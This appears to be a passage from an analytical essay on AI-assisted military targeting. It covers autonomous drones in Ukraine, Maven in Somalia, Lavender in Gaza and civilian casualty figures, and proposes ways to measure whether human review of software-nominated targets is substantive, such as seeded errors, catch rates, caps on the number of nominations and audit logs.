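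A pilot can check the target only while the link to the drone works. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its signal 250 metres from a lorry (invented figures). For the next ten seconds nobody can call it off, even if the lorry stops beside a family or a soldier climbs out with his hands raised. The pilot did decide to strike, but based on the scene ten seconds before impact. Artillery crews have always accepted such a delay, since nobody can recall a shell, but the drone adds a new risk because it can keep steering towards the wrong thing.

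Russia's army launches thousands of Molniyas, cheap drones with guidance software that follows a target once the operator has locked onto it. The software tracks an object that moves and stands out from the background, but Bondar explains that it does not recognise what kind of object that is. If another vehicle crossed in front of a targeted lorry and the lock moved to it, the software would not detect the mistake, because it cannot tell a lorry from anything else.

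Andreasen says that experienced Ukrainian pilots with a working link often fly the final attack by hand, because they hit more often than the software does and can see when the lock has slipped. For now, then, letting these pilots fly the attack is more effective and also keeps a human checking the target. But Bondar's earlier research, summarised in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), found that drones with AI guidance can often destroy a target with one or two attempts instead of eight or nine. If the software becomes better than a good pilot, commanders will have a strong reason to use it even when the link works.

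Russia may already have removed the communication link from some of its attack drones. Ukrainian specialists examined V2U drones intercepted in October and November 2025 and found no modem or other means of outside communication, although versions from that summer had one. The drones also carried a computer powerful enough to run image recognition. Bondar concludes that the V2U is likely fully autonomous and that Russia keeps using it despite civilian casualties. In 2025 she still said that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield, as Nover reported in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

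The evidence comes largely from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The drone has no modem, so nobody can intervene after launch, but a crew could have loaded a fixed target beforehand. The claim that it selects its own targets is based on its onboard computer and Ukrainian observers' accounts of its behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* cautions that people often call a system autonomous when it only follows a programmed routine. If Bondar is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon, not a decision-support system, and the only decision left for a human to review is whether to launch it towards a place where civilians might be.

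## Whether AI recommendation makes strikes more precise

A hurried review would matter less if the software's choice of targets still led to fewer civilian deaths. Armed forces and their suppliers make roughly this claim, and the Israeli military says its tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage. The claim is hard to assess, partly because people use "precise" to mean several different things.

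### Four meanings of precision

In arguments about air strikes, precision can refer to any of the following:

- Aim: the weapon lands where the crew aimed it.
- Identification: the target is what the folder says it is.
- Harm per strike: the average strike kills or injures few civilians.
- Total harm: the whole campaign kills or injures few civilians.

A force can do well on one of these and badly on another. The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade landed where planners had aimed them, but they had identified the wrong building. Better identification can also increase the harm per strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a report on a study of 884 air operations, points out that forces may find a suspect more easily at night or around dawn, when he is at home with his family.

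Total harm also depends on the number of strikes:

total harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

In this invented example, software improves aim, identification and harm per strike, but the force also attacks four times as often.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that land where aimed | 90% | 95% |
| Targets correctly identified | 80% | 90% |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.5 | 0.3 |
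| Strikes | 100 | 400 |
| Civilians killed in total | 50 | 120 |

An official could truthfully say that each strike had become more precise, even though the force killed more than twice as many civilians. With four times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would fall only if deaths per strike fell by more than three quarters, to below 0.125.

The extra strikes could still be worth making if they destroyed launchers aimed at a town or shortened the war. David Deptula, the retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the United States once passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules, and asked how many people had died as a result. The question is fair, but no one can answer it from a count of civilians killed in strikes, and no one knows whether Omar's death would have shortened the war.

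### When better software leads to more strikes

Software increases the number of strikes only if a shortage of targets, or of time to prepare them, was limiting strikes. This was the case in Gaza, where the Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier wars. By mid-December 2023 the Israeli military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets, at over twice the daily rate of the 2021 conflict.

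CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* makes a similar claim about Iran. It calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, though planners had probably listed many of the fixed sites before the war.

In other campaigns, the delay came from approval. Deptula says a four-star general had to approve every bomb dropped early in the Afghanistan campaign. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Nominating more targets would only have lengthened the queue. But with software that could show a building was empty, commanders might have approved strikes they would otherwise have refused. Those extra strikes might then have raised the total harm, even if each was safer than the earlier ones.

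After US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said the command was using computer vision to find threats. She added that "we've certainly had more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Those opportunities may have come from the fighting as much as from the software, since the strikes followed a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan.

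### The case for improvement

The best argument for the software is that it could give analysts more time to study each target. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software raised the second figure to 30 per cent, staff could study each target for ten times as long without handling fewer targets. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers evidence only about output, not about errors.

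Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes sorting and labelling imagery as tedious work that can lead to burnout and errors. Kraus recounts that during one raid, an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Automatic checks for civilians may be the most promising use. Palantir has developed a check that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always uses the global no-strike list. Because that list may be out of date, users can add other data, such as phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. Another Palantir program can mark civilians that AI detects in the area, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each one. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab if its data had included an ordinary web map.

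But users choose the search radius, the data and the number of checks, so a commander in a hurry can make the search very narrow. A Just Security article on AI and protected emblems, such as the red cross, also argues that the United States lacks a clear standard for measuring compliance and so falls short of its duty to take constant care.

Software could also improve estimates of harm. Lauren Spink of CIVIC, a civilian-protection group, suggests using data on local building materials and terrain to model how a weapon would damage essential infrastructure. She thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to study who lives near a target.

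An American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven had no part in it. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team claimed the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might have detected people near the car whom the crew missed. But the crew's main mistake was to take an aid worker for a militant, and software that recognised a car and a man would not have corrected that.

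A Lawfare piece published after the Minab strike makes a more cautious version of the argument. It blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not AI, and says the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. None of these advocates cites a campaign in which civilian deaths fell because of the software.

### How accurately Maven detects objects

Published accuracy figures for one part of the process, Maven's recognition of objects in images, vary widely. Trajectory Magazine repeats an early report of about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against yellow ground. The first models sometimes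 scored below 10 per cent in new terrain.

In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

These percentages may not all measure the same thing. "Accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that a program finds or the share of its alerts that are right. If the 2024 figures refer to the share of objects found, the software could help analysts even though it finds fewer objects than they do. Analysts working alone would miss 16 per cent of objects. If the software missed 40 per cent independently of them, the two together would miss 0.16 × 0.40, or 6.4 per cent. The gain would shrink if analysts looked less carefully because they had the software, and its false alarms would add to their work.

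The older figures are now mainly of historical interest. The NGA, the US agency that runs Maven's image recognition, says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its work has improved the models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The models have probably improved a great deal, but the agency gives no numbers or test conditions.

### Somalia before and after Maven

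The closest thing to a test of Maven's effect on civilians comes from Somalia, where Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, uses Manson's date of December 2017 for Maven's arrival at the air base where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's version, gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

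| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths.

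The change in the rate is less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A few very deadly strikes could also move the average.

Policy changes are a more obvious explanation than software for much of the rise. Earlier in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that authority moved away from the White House. In a report described by The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International concluded that the looser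 rules had allowed fatal mistakes and misidentification. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

The new rules took effect before Maven arrived, so the earlier period already includes some months of looser control. The military also used private contractors more extensively, and it first struck Islamic State's Somali branch on 3 November 2017. Strikes on that branch explain little of the rise, since Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 15 of them up to January 2025.

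It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can tell which strikes Maven influenced.

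The casualty counts have their own problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is difficult to know who carried out an attack in Somalia because several forces operate there. Airwars may also have added cases or changed how it counts them. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' estimate for all the years since 2007 as 71 to 139 deaths, but the new minimum for just four of those years is 104. Both estimates are far above Africa Command's figure at the time, which was two.

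A count of civilian casualties can also leave out serious mistakes. Shabibi's article includes a photograph of survivors of a US strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly fighters. The attackers misidentified them, more than a year before Maven arrived, and a civilian total would not include those deaths.

Shabibi therefore has good reason to say there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. Maven might have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been under the looser rules, or it might have added dangerous strikes, and the totals could look the same either way. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept acknowledges these limits. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures.

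### The van at Barisha

One strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a disputed attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

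The survivor, Barakat Barakat, told NPR that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

The US military says the men were combatants. It first claimed that its helicopters had come under fire from the van, but according to Truthout, a formerly classified document acknowledges that this was untrue. The document also says that explosions from the van after the strike indicated weapons on board. Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) notes that the military found no weapons. In a 14-page review, described in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, the military concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians.

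That review was weak. WFDD, a radio station that carried NPR's findings, reports that the Pentagon never contacted Barakat. The Pentagon's only evidence that the men were fighters was the troops' split-second judgment in the dark. Estrin (2024) reported that officials were reinvestigating, but the Pentagon never released the results.

If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. Without the alert, the van might have driven past unnoticed. If armed men had been inside, the same alert might have saved American soldiers, so commanders have good reason to want such alerts. But software that finds more vehicles also creates more decisions about who is inside them, without making those decisions any easier.

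### What the Gaza death toll can show

The totals from Gaza are much larger, but even less suited to measuring the effect of software. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database of named fighters listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 people killed. The named fighters made up 17 per cent of that total, and the outlets concluded that about five in six of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect.

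The share of fighters could be higher than 17 per cent, because the database leaves out fighters whom the army killed without identifying them and people who fought without belonging to either group. Israeli officials have publicly claimed as many as 20,000 dead militants, which would raise the share to 38 per cent. The share could also be lower, because the health ministry's count leaves out many bodies under rubble and analysts may have counted some civilians among the 8,900 fighters.

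Either share is strong evidence that the campaign killed many civilians, whatever the army's rules said about individual strikes. But it doesn't measure how well Lavender or the Gospel identified targets. The deaths include people killed by artillery and ground troops, and neither the database nor the ministry's count shows which strikes began with a software recommendation. Even if Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, as reported, most of the dead could still be civilians, because a bomb dropped on a correctly identified man at home may also kill his family and neighbours.

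The figures also can't show what would have happened without the software. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that faster warfare in Gaza meant faster civilian deaths, but accepts that AI was not the only cause. At about the same time as Israel expanded its use of the software, it also loosened its limits on civilian deaths and decided to bomb junior militants in their homes. Similarly, the rules in Somalia changed shortly before Maven arrived.

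### The comparison that would answer the question

Researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without the software under the same rules. Few people would accept assigning real attacks at random, but armed forces rarely give new software to every command on the same day, so researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in precision in a region that received the software with the change over the same period in a similar region that didn't.

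Suppose commanders loosen the strike rules in two regions, but only one receives the software. The figures are invented.

| | Software region, before | Software region, after | Other region, before | Other region, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 50 | 150 | 50 | 80 |
| Civilian deaths | 20 | 75 | 20 | 48 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Deaths per strike rose less in the region with the software than in the other region, so the software appears to have made each strike safer than it would have been under the new rules without it. Researchers who looked only at the region with the software would conclude the opposite, because deaths per strike rose there too. The software also appears to have added 70 strikes and 27 deaths. These estimates hold only if the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers would also have to record differences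 in terrain, enemy and the intensity of the fighting.

To test whether AI recommendation makes strikes more precise, researchers would need to know what the software did in each strike, since proposing a target is different from passing a message to a gun crew. They would also need to know the rules in force and the expected number of civilian deaths. Afterwards, investigators who didn't know whether the software had contributed would have to establish who died and whether the target matched its description in the target folder. If there were too many strikes to investigate, they could take a random sample, which would have to include strikes the military had recorded as successes.

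The US military may not have even the most basic of these records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the February 2024 strikes in Iraq. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to select targets.

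Records of the results are incomplete too. Long War Journal reports that the United States has carried out at least 207 strikes in Somalia since January 2025, and that Africa Command no longer includes casualty assessments in its announcements. But the Pentagon can still produce such assessments when Congress requires them. In a report made public in August 2026, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could require future reports to cover all strikes, including those that harmed nobody, and to state what part software played in each.

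## How to tell whether approval is substantive, and how to make it so

According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that an approval button alone does not show that a human controls a decision. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, which could have described how its reviewers work.

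Faas and colleagues cite an argument that, to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. A working reject button provides only the power to intervene.

American policy has not settled what else the reviewer needs. President Trump's June memorandum on military AI calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would do it or what it would involve (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The "or" means that a recorded approval might satisfy that clause even if the approver had read nothing.

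### Time, opened records and second opinions

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, because software can record when a reviewer opens a folder and when they approve it. A very short time can disprove a claim of careful review. If the case for a target rests on ten minutes of video and the reviewer approved it after 20 seconds, the reviewer did not watch the whole video. A long review is only weak evidence of care, since the reviewer may have been waiting for a file to load.

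Average review times can also mislead. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of five doubtful nominations and ten seconds on each of 95 others averages just over a minute per nomination. That may be a sensible way to work, or it may neglect the other 95, depending on how the reviewer chose the five.

A log of the records each reviewer opened is better evidence of whether approval is substantive. Israeli analysts could reportedly click through to the information behind Lavender's predictions, and a log would show how often they did. Reviewers who opened only the summary did not compare it with the underlying information. But people can open a record without reading it, and they will learn to do so if their superiors count clicks.

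In a more demanding test, a second reviewer assesses some of the nominations without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's decision. The rate at which the two agree means little on its own. If each rejected one nomination in ten at random, they would still agree about 82 per cent of the time, because both would approve most of them. The cases where they disagree are more useful, because someone can investigate them.

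If investigators can establish which of the rejected nominations really were wrong, they can also estimate how many mistakes both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer found 40 wrong nominations, the second found 50, and 20 were on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the mistakes that the first had found. If they worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the mistakes, so there were about 100:

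total mistakes ≈ found by first × found by second ÷ found by both

Together they found 70, so there are about 30 that neither found. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers rely on the same false record, because they will miss the same mistakes. For example, two reviewers who trusted the old database entry for the Minab school would have agreed with each other and both missed the error.

### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

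An armed force could publish the share of nominations its reviewers reject, and an extreme figure would be informative. If a sample showed that one nomination in ten was wrong, and reviewers had rejected none of the last 1,000, the review would clearly have failed, but a rejection rate of 10 per cent would be much harder to interpret.

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

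| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Right nominations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 90 |
| Share of approved targets that are correct | 98% | 90% |

Reviewer B did no better than someone who rejected every tenth nomination unread, and left the list no more accurate. If commanders responded to public criticism by requiring reviewers to reject 10 per cent of nominations, every reviewer could comply without making the list more accurate.

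The same problem arises in airport baggage screening. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* separates four outcomes, because a screener can stop or pass a bag and the bag can be dangerous or harmless. A count of stopped bags combines the dangerous ones with the harmless ones. To judge a targeting reviewer, staff need to know what share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects and what share of right ones. In the example, A rejects about 2 per cent of the right nominations and B rejects 10 per cent. But staff can calculate these figures only if they know which nominations were wrong.

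### What a seeded test can prove

With a seeded error, staff know the answer because they wrote the false nomination themselves. Suppose they slip 30 of these into a reviewer's queue over several weeks, and the reviewer approves all of them. If the reviewer's true catch rate is c, the chance of missing all 30 is (1 − c)³⁰. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The staff can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that this reviewer catches fewer than about 10 per cent of mistakes like the seeded ones. A reviewer who caught 10 per cent would miss all 30 seeded mistakes only about 4 per cent of the time.

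Thirty cases are enough to detect a very bad review but too few to measure a good one precisely. If the reviewer catches 24 of the 30, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 90 per cent.

The test also takes time. If 12 reviewers share 1,000 nominations a day and staff add ten seeded errors daily, the reviewers together will see 30 seeded errors in three days, but it would take 36 days for each of them to see 30. A commander could soon learn that review was failing, but would need over a month to learn which reviewers needed help.

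Staff would also need to slip in nominations they know to be right, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### False weapons in airport luggage

Many airports already test their screeners this way. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, then records whether the screener notices it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these inserted threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Earlier studies cited in that paper found rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

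The false threats may also improve screening. Real bombs are extremely rare, so screeners are prone to the same prevalence effect as radiologists looking for rare cancers. Adding false threats gives them more threats to find. It also gives them regular feedback, which a targeting reviewer seldom gets.

The method works only if the false threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the test images. The screeners found a badly placed object or an unrealistic scenario in 34 per cent of them, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of the images in which the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers concluded that the method still serves its purpose but needs better images.

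Unrealistic seeded errors could make a targeting staff seem much better at catching mistakes than it is. Suppose a reviewer recognises 34 per cent of the seeded folders because they look odd, and catches 40 per cent of the rest by examining the evidence. The measured catch rate would be about 60 per cent, although the reviewer would catch only 40 per cent of real mistakes.

### Radiologists given wrong answers

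Medical researchers have tested experts by giving them wrong AI readings. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was correct, they were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent, and the most experienced 45.5 per cent. These figures compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have done without the AI.

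*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans under both conditions. Where the software falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without the software and 23 per cent with it. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and among the most experienced it stayed at 63 per cent. A false aneurysm resembles a wrong target nomination, since in both cases the software points to something that isn't there. But each group provided only 30 readings in each condition, too few for a precise estimate.

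Both experiments suggest that reviewers resist bad advice better if they are good at the underlying task. General training about AI may be a poor substitute. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training. Expertise can also fade. In one study, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. If the finding holds for targeting, some reviewers may have to keep identifying targets by hand to maintain their skill.

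According to Sánchez, the evidence that AI helps is stronger because it comes from large randomised trials. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two-reader system, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Software can therefore save experts time without making them less careful, at least when researchers have tested the software and its users together.

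### When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

Data-protection law must distinguish real review from token review because some of its rules apply only when no human is involved. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, such as automatically refusing a loan. A company could try to escape the restriction by having an employee approve every refusal.

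Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in a case about closed driver accounts, because the company had not shown that its staff's involvement in the closures was more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, if an officer approves every target that the software scores above 0.9, the software has made the decision.

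These rules are not meant for national security, and they don't specify a minimum review time or catch rate. British regulators also require human input to be "meaningful", but Wilson, Swana and colleagues complain in *Humanwashing* (2026) that developers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" lets organisations present a system as safe without showing what the human contributes. Pentagon policy creates a similar incentive to claim human involvement, since it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that most autonomous ones must pass.

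Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people reduced performance. This is a good reason to doubt that any human check is better than none, and a commander with very accurate software could use it to argue for dropping review.

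The argument is weaker for a reviewer who can only reject targets. Such a reviewer may discard good nominations, which lowers overall accuracy, but cannot add a wrong target to the list. The value of the review then depends on how many wrong strikes it prevents for each good target it discards. In the earlier example, Reviewer A prevented four wrong strikes for each good target discarded, while Reviewer B prevented one for every nine.

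### What carries over to targeting

Testing reviewers on known cases should work for any task in which they approve a machine's answers, but the catch rates measured in baggage screening do not apply to target review. An X-ray of a bag shows the outline of a gun, so a skilled screener has a fair chance of finding it. A target folder may contain nothing that would reveal a mistake, in which case a low catch rate shows that the reviewer needs better evidence.

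In the other fields, people can also find out whether a decision was right. Airport staff can open the bag, and a cancer missed in breast screening usually becomes apparent eventually. After an air strike, the people who could say what a building was may be dead, and the military may control the evidence or have no access to the site. Years after the Takhar strike in Afghanistan, the NATO force and an outside researcher still disagreed about who the man in the car was. The catch rate on real nominations may therefore never be known, and the catch rate on seeded errors is only a proxy for it.

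They are an imperfect substitute because staff can only seed mistakes they have thought of. Staff could reuse old nominations that investigators later proved wrong, or replace the phone number in a sound folder with someone else's. They could also use an outdated database entry to describe a known school as a barracks. But a staff that had never considered outdated entries would not have included that test, and would have learned nothing from a good score about the risk at Minab.

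Seeding is also more dangerous in targeting. No one is hurt when a screener misses a false bomb, but if a reviewer approves a false nomination and it stays in the system, a crew could attack a real house. The software would have to withdraw each seeded error as soon as the reviewer decided, and someone outside the review team would need to confirm that none remained before orders went out. Staff could avoid this risk by using a separate training queue, but reviewers who knew they were taking a test would probably be more careful than usual.

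### Limiting the number and lengthening the difficult reviews

Limiting the number of nominations can reduce wrong approvals both by putting fewer mistakes before reviewers and by giving reviewers time to catch a larger share of them. At six minutes each, a reviewer can handle 80 nominations in an eight-hour shift. Under a cap of 80, the eighty-first would wait for another reviewer or another day. Human Rights Watch calls more generally on states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within human cognitive capacities.

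The Cipher Brief asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction when Ukraine's Avengers program identifies thousands of objects a week. A staff could look for that point in its own work by giving reviewers 40, 80 and 160 target nominations a shift, with deliberate errors planted among them. It could then cap the number per shift at the level where reviewers begin to catch a smaller share of the errors. Officers under pressure could still evade the cap by counting a list of 20 buildings as one nomination. The cap also doesn't set the order of review, and if software ranks the queue, its ranking determines which targets humans ever consider.

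Reviewers should spend more time on some nominations than others, because some mistakes would do much more harm. A rough guide is the chance that a nomination is wrong multiplied by the number of people who would die if it were. A nomination of an isolated shed that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong may need less attention than a nomination of an apartment block that has a 5 per cent chance.

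A Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, according to Just Security. This would help when the system can detect that an output is uncertain. But an outdated record can show no sign of uncertainty, so the rule might not have helped at Minab. American rules already send strikes with higher expected civilian harm to a more senior official, but this may not help either if that official receives the same information.

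### Finding evidence the software did not use

The House bill that Axios describes would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This could have exposed the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo. At Minab, however, the old database classification probably came from people, so it might have counted as the non-AI source and confirmed the wrong target. The second source needs to be independent of the first record, whether or not AI helped produce it.

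Hiding the software's label and score until the reviewer has judged the evidence also makes the review more independent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes software that reads a mammogram independently, as one of two readers, from software that shows its findings to the radiologist before the decision. It calls for careful study of the second arrangement because it influences the radiologist.

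A targeting reviewer who described a building before reading the software's label would still know that the software had selected it. Staff could mix in ordinary buildings that nobody has nominated, much as police put innocent people in an identity parade. These would also serve as seeded errors. The method works better for buildings and vehicles than for people whom the software has linked to a militia through thousands of phone records. No reviewer could work through those records in a few minutes and reach an independent conclusion.

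A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. In a simpler version, one program would argue that the building is a workshop and another would look for signs that it isn't. A specific objection, such as "there are football markings in the yard", gives a hurried reviewer something to check. But the second program may find nothing wrong if it reads the same false record, and reviewers will soon learn to ignore it if it objects to every target. The commentary also warns that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Staff could test whether the objections help by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch with and without them.

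### Logs for later audit

A useful log would record the nomination as the reviewer saw it, including the score, threshold and software version. It would also record what the reviewer opened, how long they took and why they approved or rejected the target. War on the Rocks notes that investigators reviewing the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators can't do the same for software if nobody recorded how it reached its recommendation.

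The Pentagon could not say whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, as *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) also notes. This suggests that such records were missing. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security notes that the Senate proposals offer little guidance on what those records must contain. Few of the proposals require anyone to monitor overreliance on the software.

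Auditors can use logs to improve later reviews by examining approvals that seemed to go well as well as known disasters, though this comes too late for people whose homes have already been bombed. If commanders use logs mainly to punish slow reviewers, they will encourage the fast approvals that the logs were supposed to reveal.

### When waiting also costs lives

Militaries object that every extra check takes time, and that delay can also kill people. A launcher may fire on a town while a second reviewer watches the video. War on the Rocks describes a commander responsible for many deaths who is about to leave a known compound for an unknown destination. Waiting may mean losing him. Officials also worry about falling behind their enemies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage,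 according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

The objection is correct for some targets. If deaths were the only consideration, another check would be worth making when

chance the target is wrong × chance the check reveals it × deaths from a wrong strike

is greater than

chance the target is right × chance it escapes during the check × deaths it then causes

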